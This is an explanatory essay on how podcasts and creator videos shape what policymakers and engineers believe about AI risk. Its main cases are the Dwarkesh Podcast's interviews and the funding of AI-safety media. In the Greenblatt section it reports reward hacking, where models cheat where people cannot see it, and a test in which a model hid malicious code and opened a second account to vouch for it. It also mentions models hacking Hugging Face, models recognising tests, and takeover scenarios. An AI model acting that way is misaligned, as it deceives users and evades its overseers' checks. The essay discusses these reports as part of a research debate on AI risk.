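# How podcasts, long interviews and online video shape what policymakers and engineers believe about AI risk

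## The shows, the people who make them, and how they could influence belief

Much of the public argument about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) takes place in podcasts and online videos. Heads of AI companies describe their plans there, researchers explain why those plans frighten or reassure them, and small production teams turn forecasts into films. Most of this discussion takes the form of long-form interviews and creator videos. A long-form interview is a recorded conversation, usually one to four hours long, released as a podcast, a video or both. A creator video is an explanatory or opinion video made by an independent or grant-funded channel rather than a news organisation.

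The audiences run into the millions, but only a small part of them can do much about AI: officials, legislators and their staff, company leaders, researchers and engineers. Here, "elite" refers to these people, whose beliefs directly affect AI policy or development. Ezra Klein, a columnist and podcast host at the New York Times, told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that a think-tank report may find only seven readers and still matter, because five of them are congressional staffers who have to work on the issue. A podcast might also matter with a small audience if it includes people like these staffers, or it might reach a million people without reaching any of them.

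### Kinds of channel

Technical interviews are made for listeners who know the field or are willing to learn it. The best known is the Dwarkesh Podcast, which Dwarkesh Patel started in 2020 while studying computer science in Texas. TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024) called it "vital listening for those working on the technology". Patel's guests range from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to Tony Blair, but his AI episodes typically feature an insider, someone who works or recently worked on AI at a company or in government and speaks from that experience. Patel (2026) brought together three such researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* because he wanted "the details of what's actually happening at the frontier". The 80,000 Hours Podcast, from a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems, has equally long conversations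 and spends more of them on policy.

Newspaper podcasts address people who follow politics more closely than technology. Two New York Times podcasts, The Ezra Klein Show and Interesting Times, often cover AI. On Interesting Times in 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts very fast AI progress.

On mass-audience talk shows, AI is one subject among dozens. Joe Rogan, a comedian whose show also covers fighting and diet, has discussed it with Elon Musk and with Sam Altman of OpenAI. Lex Fridman, a research scientist at MIT, lets guests speak for hours with little interruption. According to *The Idiot* (2025), a profile in the Columbia Journalism Review, Fridman hardly ever challenges a false statement and does not consider himself a journalist.

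People with money in the industry run the investor shows. CJR quotes the four hosts of All-In as promising "all things economic, tech, political, social & poker". One of them, David Sacks, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency after the 2024 election.

Explainer channels make creator videos, mostly without famous guests. Robert Miles talks to the camera about technical problems in AI safety. Rational Animations turns similar material into cartoons. AI in Context, which 80,000 Hours launched in 2025, is more cinematic. Its first long video dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which machines may wipe out humanity within a few years. The makers chose a story because they thought a video arguing step by step for the danger would need viewers who already trusted them, and a new channel had none.

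These kinds of show overlap, and people who study the channels disagree about where to draw the lines. Marcus Abramovitch (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to work out which AI safety videos give donors the most for their money. He asked about fifty people which AI safety YouTubers they followed. Everyone named Miles first, and nobody mentioned Patel. A colleague still wanted Patel in the comparison because important people watch him, while Abramovitch thought very few of Patel's episodes were about safety. Both could be right, since a show may influence beliefs about AI risk without being about AI risk.

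### How they grew

Explainers such as Miles came early. He began on Computerphile, a computer science channel, and by 2025 had been making safety videos for about ten years. The 80,000 Hours Podcast dates from 2017 and the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018. Fridman's show was a specialist programme at first. In its ninth episode, *Stuart Russell*, he introduced the conversation as part of an MIT course and of "the artificial intelligence podcast". Fridman had been lead author of a disputed study claiming that drivers using Tesla's driver-assistance system stayed attentive, and in 2019 Musk invited him to Tesla for an interview. That episode raised his viewing figures from thousands to millions, CJR reports, and other technology executives followed Musk onto the show.

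ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Within weeks, Fridman and Patel had both interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written for two decades about machines destroying humanity. In May, hundreds of AI professors and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Klein made several episodes about AI that year. He told 80,000 Hours that after a few months without a major new model, people were already moving on to other topics.

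Politicians were the next to appear on the shows, and Fridman interviewed Donald Trump in September 2024, shortly before the election. In 2025 podcasts overtook talk radio in total listening time in the United States, according to Edison Research data cited by Pew Research Center. By autumn 2026 the technical shows had turned to topics that would have seemed remote three years earlier, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

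### What a listener hears about risk

The argument about loss of control is the most abstract. Developers train an AI system rather than writing out its goals, so they cannot be certain what it has learned to pursue. For almost any goal, a system that plans well will find it useful to stay switched on and to gain money or computing power. If such a system became a superintelligence, far better than the best people at almost all intellectual tasks, people might be unable to correct or stop it. Alignment work tries to prevent this by making a system's goals match what people intend.

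Patel interviewed Paul Christiano, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI and for the US government, in November 2026. According to the summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can, and wants a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment catch up. Regular listeners know this kind of number as a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

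Misuse is easier to picture because a person causes the harm. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Klein who should be held responsible if somebody used a company's model to build a biological weapon. Klein thought the models of 2023 were too weak to give real help. If they became strong enough, he said, releasing them would be negligent, because the companies knew they could not prevent jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

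The race argument is that competition makes every other danger worse, because whoever stops to test a system loses ground to someone who does not. Miles voiced this fear on Computerphile days after the release of GPT-4, and in 2025 an advocacy channel reissued the clip as *Curb your AI safety*, with the comment that his worst fears seemed to have come true. Speakers apply the same argument to rivalry between countries but draw opposite conclusions. Some say that America must hurry or China will win. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Patel's guests Kokotajlo and the economist-minded forecaster Ege Erdil agree on nearly the reverse, that if superintelligence will need a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China.

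AI could cause job loss without being superintelligent if it could do most paid work more cheaply than people. The disagreement about job loss is largely over timelines, the estimates of when AI will reach a given level. Erdil's middle estimate for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

People who agree on little else argue that the danger is exaggerated. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and another of Fridman's guests, has called the fear of AI a moral panic. Klein told 80,000 Hours that critics from the field of AI ethics regard talk of world-ending machines as hype that sends money to a few companies and distracts from present harms such as biased or deceptive systems. Others accept the danger in principle but doubt that it will arrive soon. Two of the most popular items on Patel's site are a 2025 interview with the researcher Andrej Karpathy,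 who put human-level AI a decade away, and Patel's June 2025 essay on why he did not think it was right around the corner. But by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* he answered sceptics, including a reader who asked whether he had a "real job" in which he used these tools every day.

### Routes from a programme to a belief

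Media researchers have spent some eighty years on how broadcasts affect people, and their theories carry over to podcasts fairly well.

Media can influence belief indirectly, through other people. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues studied the American presidential campaign of 1940 expecting to find strong effects of press and radio, but found that voters were influenced more by people they knew. This led to the idea of a two-step flow, in which media reach most people through opinion leaders, who pass messages on. Elihu Katz, who had developed the idea with Lazarsfeld, reviewed later tests of it in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) and judged that they largely confirmed it. The tests also complicated it, because opinion leaders used media more than their neighbours did but were still influenced mainly by other people. Miles is an example from AI. According to the notes to an interview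 with Pour, who hosts a podcast on advanced AI, Yudkowsky's writing convinced Miles that AI safety was serious. Miles then made videos, and three people told Abramovitch that they worked in the field because of them.

Agenda-setting is the media's effect on which issues people think are important, rather than on what they think about those issues. During the 1968 campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked a hundred undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, and found that the answers closely matched the priorities of the news those voters were getting. The political scientist Bernard Cohen had already written, in a line quoted in the course text *Agenda Setting Theory*, that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Patel's work from autumn 2026 shows how this might happen with AI. Besides the two debates and the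 reply to sceptics, he discussed in *Noam Brown* (2026) how anyone would know that models were aligned before letting them improve themselves. An engineer who disagreed with every guest could still come away thinking that recursive self-improvement was the year's most important question.

Framing presents an issue so that one aspect of it governs how people judge it. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how studies of agendas moved towards framing when they began to examine which attributes of an issue the media made prominent. Rivalry with China is the obvious example in AI. A proposal to test models before release looks prudent when the conversation is about accidents, but it looks like surrender when the conversation is about who wins. Viewers sometimes notice the framing. Commenters on AI in Context's first video disliked its US-versus-China framing, among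 other things.

Trust in the host could also influence what listeners believe. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl argued in 1956 that radio and television gave audiences an illusion of meeting performers face to face, "as if they were in the circle of one's peers" (quoted in Reagle, *Parasocial relationships, 'stans', and 'try guys'*). They called this one-sided sense of knowing someone a para-social relationship. The reference entry *parasocial interaction* gives the example of a long-time viewer who believes a news anchor's account of events over a stranger's. Horton and Wohl based their description on observation and ran no experiment to measure the effect. Still, podcasts seem especially well suited to creating such relationships. A researcher who has listened to Patel for two hundred hours may take a guest seriously because Patel does.

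In the last and simplest route, a listener hears a good argument and changes their mind. A three-hour interview has room for premises, objections and replies that a news item would cut. In his interview with Patel, for example, Christiano described a concrete scenario of how an AI takeover could happen. Experiments can measure whether such arguments change people's beliefs and how long the changes last.

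### Why influence is hard to prove

Listeners choose what they hear, so if engineers who follow the Dwarkesh Podcast worry more about superintelligence than other engineers, the podcast may have worried them, or they may have sought it out because they were already worried. The second possibility is a selection effect, a misleading pattern that arises because the listeners, or the guests, are not a random sample. The evidence from Abramovitch's three career-changers has the same weakness. It shows that Miles's videos can matter to someone, but people who watched without changing careers had no reason to come forward, and the three may already have been moving toward the field.

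Guests and hosts often know the officials they are thought to influence. Klein said he had been "around these conversations" when people warned Senator Chuck Schumer, then drafting a framework for AI law, that his demand for explainable AI might be impossible to meet. If Klein had pressed for explainability on his show and Schumer had then asked for it, outsiders could not have known whether the show or a private conversation had influenced him. Sriram Krishnan co-hosted a technology podcast before he became a White House adviser on AI in 2025, but he had also been a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, which gave him other ways to be heard.

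Researchers need to know an episode's counterfactual influence, which is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Patel's own change of view shows how hard that is to determine. Between June 2025 and November 2026 he went from arguing that human-level AI was not close to predicting superintelligence by 2030. In that time he interviewed many of the best-informed people in the industry, and AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics, which he discussed with Brown. His guests, the mathematical results, or his guests' explanations of those results may have changed his mind. The cause is unclear even though Patel thinks aloud on public recordings, so it will be no clearer for a Senate aide who listens on the way to work.

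### Three views, and where they part

People interested in these channels hold roughly three views of them. The first is that the channels give decision-makers detailed insider knowledge they would not get elsewhere. The second, more suspicious view is that the channels serve the people who fund them or appear on them, such as a chief executive who wants friendly publicity or a donor who wants the public alarmed. The third is that the channels mostly repeat what events, texts and lobbying have already made prominent. Klein leans towards this third view, at least about legislation. He expects AI law to follow a visible disaster, with Congress adopting whichever ideas are available at the time.

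The views overlap, and a single episode can inform its listeners and flatter its guest. They part on four questions.

1. Do the people who decide actually listen? The informing view needs them to, in person or through their staff. The deflationary view can live with any answer.
2. Does listening change what they believe, or does it mainly please people who already agreed?
3. Do episodes change what policymakers say and do? A senator may quote a podcast for a position that came from a lobbyist or from the morning's news.
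4. Which arguments spread, and what does the format do to them on the way? If the channels inform, the better-supported arguments should travel furthest and arrive more or less intact. If they serve funders and guests, the arguments that travel should be the ones that suit those people. If they only repeat, the mix should follow the headlines.

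## The view that long interviews bring insider knowledge to people who decide

The case for long interviews starts from how few people build the most advanced AI. Jasmine Sun, who writes about the culture of San Francisco's AI companies, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that because there are so few of them, their personal beliefs can determine what a company builds and whom it sells to. Her example was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and turns down Chinese customers, against its commercial interest, because its leaders do not think authoritarian governments should have frontier AI. An official who wants to know what such a company will do next therefore has good reason to study its leaders' beliefs, and can learn more about those beliefs from a three-hour interview than from a press release.

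### From a week of reading to a quoted transcript

Patel's reputation rests on his preparation. Patel (2026) explains in *How I prep for interviews* that he spends about a week on each guest. He reads, makes flashcards that a program will test him on for years, and writes working code for the algorithms an AI researcher is likely to discuss. He told Mercury's *Deep Dives* that he talked to a dozen AI researchers before interviewing Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. While preparing to interview Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI system by rewarding it for good results), he read for days before he noticed that he could not explain how a reward from outside the system affects any particular setting inside it. A reporter with an afternoon to prepare would be unlikely to find that gap or have time to fill it.

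Patel's reading affects what he can ask. He says the podcast has taught him to hold back his own assertions and get the guest to make a point, which he can then challenge or clarify. He also regularly asks company heads how long it will be before AI replaces his video editors. He likes the question because he understands that job and knows why current models fail at it.

Long interviews let Patel stay on a subject after the guest has given the prepared answer. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, came on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026, they spent more than thirty-seven minutes on whether America should sell AI chips to China. A long conversation can also show that a disagreement is smaller than it looks. In November 2026, he expected Kokotajlo and Erdil to debate, but they agreed much more than he had thought they would, and much more than their headline dates suggested.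 Erdil saw a chance of about 20% that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo a chance of more than 50%. Both thought this likely enough that society needs a plan.

Guests have their own reasons to appear. The Economist's *Dwarkesh Patel: the man who has the ear of Silicon Valley* (2025) called Patel "Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster", and TIME reported that Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg had praised his work, so a guest can expect colleagues and rivals to listen. Christiano wanted to warn people about AI. He gave three lectures on the danger of an AI takeover, and on Patel's show he put the chance that AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three. Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, thought the episode was more of a platform for its guest than usual.

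Guests sometimes say more than a press office would. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left to start Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion while the public knew almost nothing about it. In November 2025 he told Patel that the years since 2020 had been an age of scaling, when progress came from making models bigger, and that 2026 would begin another age of research. This suggested which direction one of the field's most influential scientists favored, though he gave no product plan. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day, with the main points and commentary.

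### An argument tested in public

In August 2026 Patel interviewed Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety as chief scientist at Redwood Research, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel said at the start that he had long been sceptical of recursive self-improvement and wanted to hear the case for it. The episode's title suggests runaway superintelligence by 2032. Greenblatt himself estimated that AI would fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031 and beat people at every job around 2033. He expected the second to follow within about a year of the first, whenever the first happened.

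Greenblatt's argument starts from how companies already train models with reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks whose results a computer can check. AI research has plenty of these tasks. A company can have a model train a small network on eight chips, measure the network's performance, and reward the model for any improvement. The measurement shows partial success, which is often harder to see in mathematics, and separate improvements usually add up. Greenblatt expects a model with enough of this practice to become good at the larger research job, because skills learned on small problems have carried over fairly well so far. Once models match the best human researchers, they can build better models, which speed up the research again. His median guess was that this would produce four or five years of AI progress in one year.

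Patel wanted to know what that would take, so they worked through the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ calculations, and Greenblatt thought Anthropic's Mythos had taken a little over a thousand times as many. He estimated that a company using today's methods and only the computing power used to train GPT-3 could train a model moderately better than GPT-4, or about as good as the best model of three years earlier. By that estimate, better methods alone had produced in six or seven years the progress that the field, with its growing supply of chips, had made in three or four. Five years of progress without extra computing power would need roughly eight years' worth of better methods, which the automated researchers would have to find in one year.

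Patel first objected that AI had found counterexamples to mathematical conjectures but had invented nothing like group theory. He said AI research might also depend on ideas whose value takes a long time to check, such as scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with a model's size, data and computing power. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is a shallow field compared with mathematics, and that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly. He thought AI was more likely to lack practical judgement about which experiments to run. When Patel asked which part of the work was hardest to check, Greenblatt named decisions about very large training runs, which a company can attempt only a few times.

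They also disagreed about how much data matters. Patel believed that models had become good at programming largely because companies had paid experts to record their judgement, and he doubted that AI could learn to run a chip factory or get a bill through Congress without similar records. He cited a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize as a sign of what expert data is worth. Greenblatt answered that AI companies probably spend ten or twenty times as much on computing as on data. Patel replied that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. Greenblatt accepted this but pointed out that if spending does not measure importance, the price of Mechanize is weak evidence for Patel's view.

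Patel doubted that an AI that mastered research would also be good at politics. He said a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran would not know what to do. Greenblatt thought a fast learner with some time to prepare would do rather well. He added that AI could transform the world without political skill if it excelled at designing chips, robots and factories. Patel compared this to arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships and machine guns but no idea how Parliament works.

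They then discussed whom such systems should serve. Patel read out parts of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave, and complained that it does not make Claude the user's advocate, as a lawyer would be. Greenblatt said Patel had slightly overstated this and read out passages that pointed the other way. Like Patel, he preferred an AI that represents its user, but he gave the counterargument that a government staffed by obedient AI systems would have no employees who might refuse an order or expose a crime.

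Greenblatt fears that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, could lead to an AI takeover. Companies punish the cheating they catch but still reward the cheating they miss, so training may teach models to cheat where people cannot see it. He described a recent test in which Mythos proposed a change containing hidden malicious code to a public software project. When the maintainer objected, the model opened a second account to vouch for the change. For much more capable models that ran large parts of the economy, taking control might be the most reliable way to score well. Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by 2040 at 35 to 40%.

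Patel replied that parents also punish children, and most children learn not to steal rather than to steal in secret. Anthropic had found less misbehaviour in newer models in its own audits, though the decline was not steady, and Patel asked how anyone could falsify a theory that predicted more danger as the results improved. Greenblatt said that worsening results would worry him more, but that models probably recognise most of these tests. He had predicted that misconduct would become rarer but more serious, and he admitted that a recent rise in its frequency had surprised him. Patel also expected society to act once AI had caused smaller disasters. Greenblatt thought it might, unless rivalry between the United States and China made stopping too great a disadvantage.

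By the end, Patel was more willing to believe that automation could greatly speed up AI research, though he was unsure it could fit five years of progress into one. He was also more inclined to think that reward hacking could persist and grow much more dangerous, but he was "still not on board" with the idea that a takeover was very likely. Greenblatt kept his conclusions but conceded that the arguments for them were complicated and hard to judge, and that he might be getting a lot wrong.

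Patel had told Greenblatt about an experiment with a student, Jerry Han, to test whether language models had improved since 2019 because of better data or better methods. Greenblatt expected the gains from data to come mostly from researchers learning how to choose and filter text, and little from paid experts. Patel reported the result in November, after spending perhaps as much as $100,000 on computing. Data explained more of the progress than model design did, and it had improved mainly because researchers had better ways to filter text and generate it artificially. This supports Greenblatt, but only for the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Patel's objection had been mostly about the expert-made tasks used after that stage.

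In the same month, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, explained his new forecast. He gave some of the credit to debates "both on and off the podcast", and one argument from the interview reappears in the essay. In August he had considered it a weakness that AI proved results without inventing theories. In November he still saw that limit but thought it hardly mattered for AI research, where companies want whatever makes training work better and have needed little new theory. This is close to what Greenblatt had told him. Events also influenced him toward this view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, covers Patel's change of mind as one of many that followed a report by METR, an independent evaluation group, on Anthropic's pace of research. Patel may have taken the reasoning from the interview and become confident enough to accept it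 because of later events.

Other people could examine the reasoning too, because the show published a transcript. Mowshowitz went through the episode point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*. He traced Patel's objections to a single assumption, that AI learns a task only from checkable examples of that task, and he thought this was wrong even for current models. He was closer to Greenblatt's position but thought Greenblatt was too optimistic about how safe careful work would make AI.

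### A former official on what the White House expected

Ezra Klein told his listeners in March 2025 that people from AI companies and government had been coming to him for months to say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was two or three years away. AGI would be able to do almost any mental task a person can. One of these people was Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI. Klein interviewed him partly because he had been at the centre of AI policy and no AI company was paying him.

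In the Ezra Klein Show episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), Buchanan predicted "extraordinarily capable AI systems" within a couple of years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency. He said this was not corporate hype, because in the White House he had seen "trend lines that looked very clear".

Buchanan also explained why the government was poorly placed to respond. The Department of Defense had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, the internet and GPS, so officials understood those technologies and could influence their direction. Private companies had paid for AI, and officials had neither that understanding nor that influence. Buchanan also worried about security at the companies. He said their staff talked about techniques of tremendous value at San Francisco house parties, though they did not share the models themselves. In a memorandum of October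 2024, the administration had offered to help the companies protect themselves, but it had only a few months left to follow up.

Klein's questions made the argument about China more specific. He said that almost everyone in American AI policy agreed that the United States must reach AGI first, and he asked Buchanan why. Buchanan talked about breaking into computer networks, defending them, and analysing satellite images, of which the United States collects more than its analysts can examine. Klein pointed out that if AI can analyse everything a state collects, each additional piece of data becomes more valuable, and states have more reason to spy. Buchanan agreed and said that this would make legal protections for citizens' data more important.

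Not much of this was secret, and Buchanan said that the administration had been open about the satellite images. Listeners got a former official's judgement of which public facts mattered most, and they had to take some of that judgement on trust. Buchanan gave no figures for his trend lines when Klein first asked what was coming, and Klein, who said he was already convinced, had little reason to press him. The title was also stronger than Buchanan's own view. He disliked the term AGI and was not sure that a system meeting the usual definition would arrive within four years. It was unclear how much weight to give the number of people who had contacted Klein, since insiders talk to one another and may all have been repeating the same few forecasts.

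Later events have made the forecast look better. In November 2026, Patel wrote that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. An official who took Buchanan seriously in March 2025 would have had more than a year to prepare.

### What a guest can keep back

One objection is that a friendly host cannot get a guest to reveal what the guest wants to hide. Patel has friends among AI researchers, and any guest can decline to come back. His interview with Huang gives the objection some support. In the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, one listener called Huang "totally evasive". Another suggested a line of questioning that might have made Huang admit that selling chips to China speeds up its AI development, but conceded that it would have been hard to think of during the interview.

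People who value the format can reply that these comments show it working. Patel pursued the subject long enough for listeners to tell where Huang had avoided a question, and one listener also thought the interview had "mask-off moments". A hostile interviewer might have got a shorter conversation or none at all. Patel mainly wants to know how his guests reason, and they are more likely to explain this to someone who understands the subject and keeps asking follow-up questions.

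This reply is less convincing when the guest is withholding a fact. Few possible guests knew more than Greenblatt about how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. But he could not discuss the incident because he was helping to lead the investigation into it, so Patel said he would "speculate wildly". Greenblatt also complained that AI companies publish too little for outsiders to tell whether they are fixing reward hacking or only hiding it. Employers also influence who appears. For his September debate on recursive self-improvement, Patel chose researchers from what he called "openish companies", and the most secretive companies presumably provide fewer guests.

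The choice of guests also leaves out people who aren't in positions of power. *Between Hype and History*, a review in American Affairs of the book Patel made from his interviews, points out that oral historians have traditionally recorded such people, including steelworkers and miners, because events looked different to them than to executives.

Sun's reporting gives some idea of how the people who build AI see it when they are not speaking for their employers. She talked to researchers at the leading companies off the record, for an hour each. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary seventeen-year-old, most had none. Whatever their politics, the great majority of people she knew in the industry expected AI to displace huge numbers of jobs within a few years. It was not unusual for a researcher to think there was about a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone.

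Company leaders say similar things in public, so people can hear about the danger in recorded interviews, but they seem to learn less there about how staff justify their work. Many staff believed that AI would cure diseases and make everyone richer, which podcast guests often say. But Sun also found a widespread belief that somebody would build superintelligence whatever any one person did, so staff might as well take part and own a share of the proceeds. A smaller number did not much care whether people stayed in control. One man at a conference told her he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things.

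Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, wondered whether this was just posturing. Sun agreed that some of it was. She said that talk of a "permanent underclass", made up of everyone without a stake in AI, was partly an edgy joke but was also affecting people's careers. A friend doing a doctorate at Berkeley had told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to finish early and join AI companies.

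Sun's evidence is anecdotal. Some of the researchers were her friends, and nobody else can check what they said. If she is right, an official who relied on recorded interviews would learn a lot about timelines and training methods but could miss how many of the people building AI think the outcome is already fixed. That matters to anyone who hopes those people would support a slowdown. Sun described these views on a podcast, but she had to leave out the names, so no host could question the people who held them.

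## The view that the channels serve those who fund them or appear on them

Unlike the researchers who confided in Sun anonymously, hosts, guests and sponsors usually have something to gain from a podcast. Some critics judge the channels mainly by these interests. Some say that philanthropists who fear AI are paying to spread alarm. Others say that AI companies and their investors use friendly shows, several of which they own, to promote themselves and weaken the case for regulation.

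### Donors and alarm

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book about the "techlash" against technology companies and publishes the newsletter AI Panic, argues that some AI safety organisations spread fear through questionable surveys and media work, then use it to justify regulation. In *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*, an episode of the podcast AI Inside, she discussed groups with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. These groups have put hundreds of millions of dollars into work on AI danger. The organisations she discussed include Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

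If she is right about the money, people should be careful about treating sources that agree as independent. A Senate aide might read a survey of researchers, hear a non-profit's director on a podcast and watch a documentary, and conclude that three independent sources agree. If the same few donors support all three, their agreement is weaker evidence. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes the related argument that effective altruists and the overlapping rationalist community shape the discussion of AI risk, and that news coverage should reflect this.

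David Sacks, the All-In host who became a White House adviser, calls the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune (2025) that it is far from the unified operation Sacks describes. Weiss-Blatt's own map of the network has hundreds of entries, though hundreds of groups can depend on a handful of donors. The groups' different aims are stronger evidence that they don't act as one. Some campaign for a pause in AI development, while Open Philanthropy has funded technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic, which a pause would stop.

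In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (April 2026), Weiss-Blatt criticised a new documentary for seating Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Yudkowsky, whom she described as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. That is an unfair summary of his work, but she has a point about balance, because viewers who see one expert from each side cannot tell how many experts each side has.

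The same month, The Washington Post described how the money was reaching online video, in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. For about a decade, wealthy technology donors had tried to persuade elite institutions, and their grants had helped people who took the risk of extinction seriously find jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Now some of the groups also wanted to persuade the public.

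The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. ControlAI then paid established creators. One collaboration reached 1.6 million views, and an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, reached 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded thirty projects through a programme it started in 2025, and the programme's application form gave a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

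The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required that 60% of what they made in that time be about AI's impact on society. The Post did not say who paid for the fellowship. Mox, which runs a similar programme, advertised a paid three-month fellowship for twenty video-makers as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage", on the grounds that a dollar buys two hours of viewing. It named the Dwarkesh Podcast, Miles and AI in Context as models. A marketing blog, Winsome Marketing, described another residency with a funding goal of $800,000, about 60% of it from MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

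The Frame rule allowed videos about jobs as well as extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts on TikTok mostly about work. A creator could have met the quota by arguing that AI will be good for employment. So the fellowship paid for a subject and left the conclusion open, which is closer to agenda-setting than to buying an opinion. ControlAI's sponsorship is more targeted, because it campaigns for a particular policy and chooses which creators to approach.

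Neither ControlAI nor Green hid the arrangement from the Post. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, explained the strategy and its results, and Green discussed the paid episode in a statement. The Post did not report what each video told viewers about the money. A hostile blogger at fromjason.xyz, who went through Green's AI videos several times, listed ControlAI among the sources Green cited. Viewers could therefore have found the name, but they would still have needed to know that ControlAI is a campaign group.

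The blogger was angry because he thinks alarm helps large AI companies achieve regulatory capture, in which businesses shape the rules to keep out competitors. Sacks might share this view. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that talk of extinction has drawn policymakers away from proven harms. The industry's political groups claim more narrowly that safety campaigners want rules that would favour Anthropic. They can point to two donors to AI safety groups, Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook and Jaan Tallinn of Skype, who were also early investors in Anthropic.

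Yet some of the groups want an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, which would stop Anthropic's work too. Kokotajlo denied to the Post that campaigners raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he thought many campaigners were too friendly with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much. If he is right, the money and friendships may limit what alarmed people ask for more than they create alarm.

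### When the host works for the White House

Sacks is the clearest example for people who think the shows serve the industry. While in government, he kept his ties to All-In and to his investment firm, Craft Ventures. According to a November 2025 New York Times investigation, summarised by SFist (2025), he took the job on condition that he could keep working with the firm. Fortune (2025) reported from the same investigation that he kept hundreds of technology investments, many of which stood to gain from the policies he supported.

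On 23 July 2025, the Trump administration published its AI plan at "Winning the AI Race", an event in Washington. All-In hosted it with the Hill and Valley Forum, a coalition of legislators and technology investors, and Fortune (2025) described the event as a live podcast. The organisers' press release, reposted in Whom You Know's *President Donald J. Trump to Deliver Keynote Address* (2025), called Trump's speech his first major address on AI since returning to office. He also signed executive orders there (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit*, 2025).

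The Times obtained a proposal in which All-In suggested that sponsors pay $1 million each to take part in private receptions and other activities around the summit. According to a translated passage carried by ChainCatcher, the Times also reported that the plan worried some officials and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, stepped in to prevent All-In from being the only host. According to All Global News, Sacks's lawyers replied that the summit was non-profit and that All-In had lost money on it.

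Sacks rejected the whole investigation. In The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025), his lawyers accuse the newspaper that investigated him of ignoring ethics guidance to support a story it had already decided on. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules for part-time government employees and that the Office of Government Ethics had decided which investments he must sell. He also had ethics waivers, which let an official act on matters that would otherwise raise a conflict of interest. The ethics expert Kathleen Clark told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2025), that the waivers were a sham and amounted to a pardon in advance.

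Whoever is right about the law, Sacks was helping to write the policy that he and his co-hosts discussed, so All-In could hardly question the government's AI plan from outside. This is less familiar to listeners than the conflict of interest of a host who praises a company while owning shares in it, which they can allow for. Sacks has since left the White House and started his own political fund-raising group. The show has other connections to people in power. When Axios interviewed his co-host Chamath Palihapitiya, it introduced him as someone whose opinions "carry weight in The White House".

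None of this shows that a broadcast changed anyone's mind. Sacks and Trump could speak privately whenever they liked. All-In may have mattered because it helped Sacks become the kind of person a president appoints, and no study of listeners would detect that influence.

### Company shows

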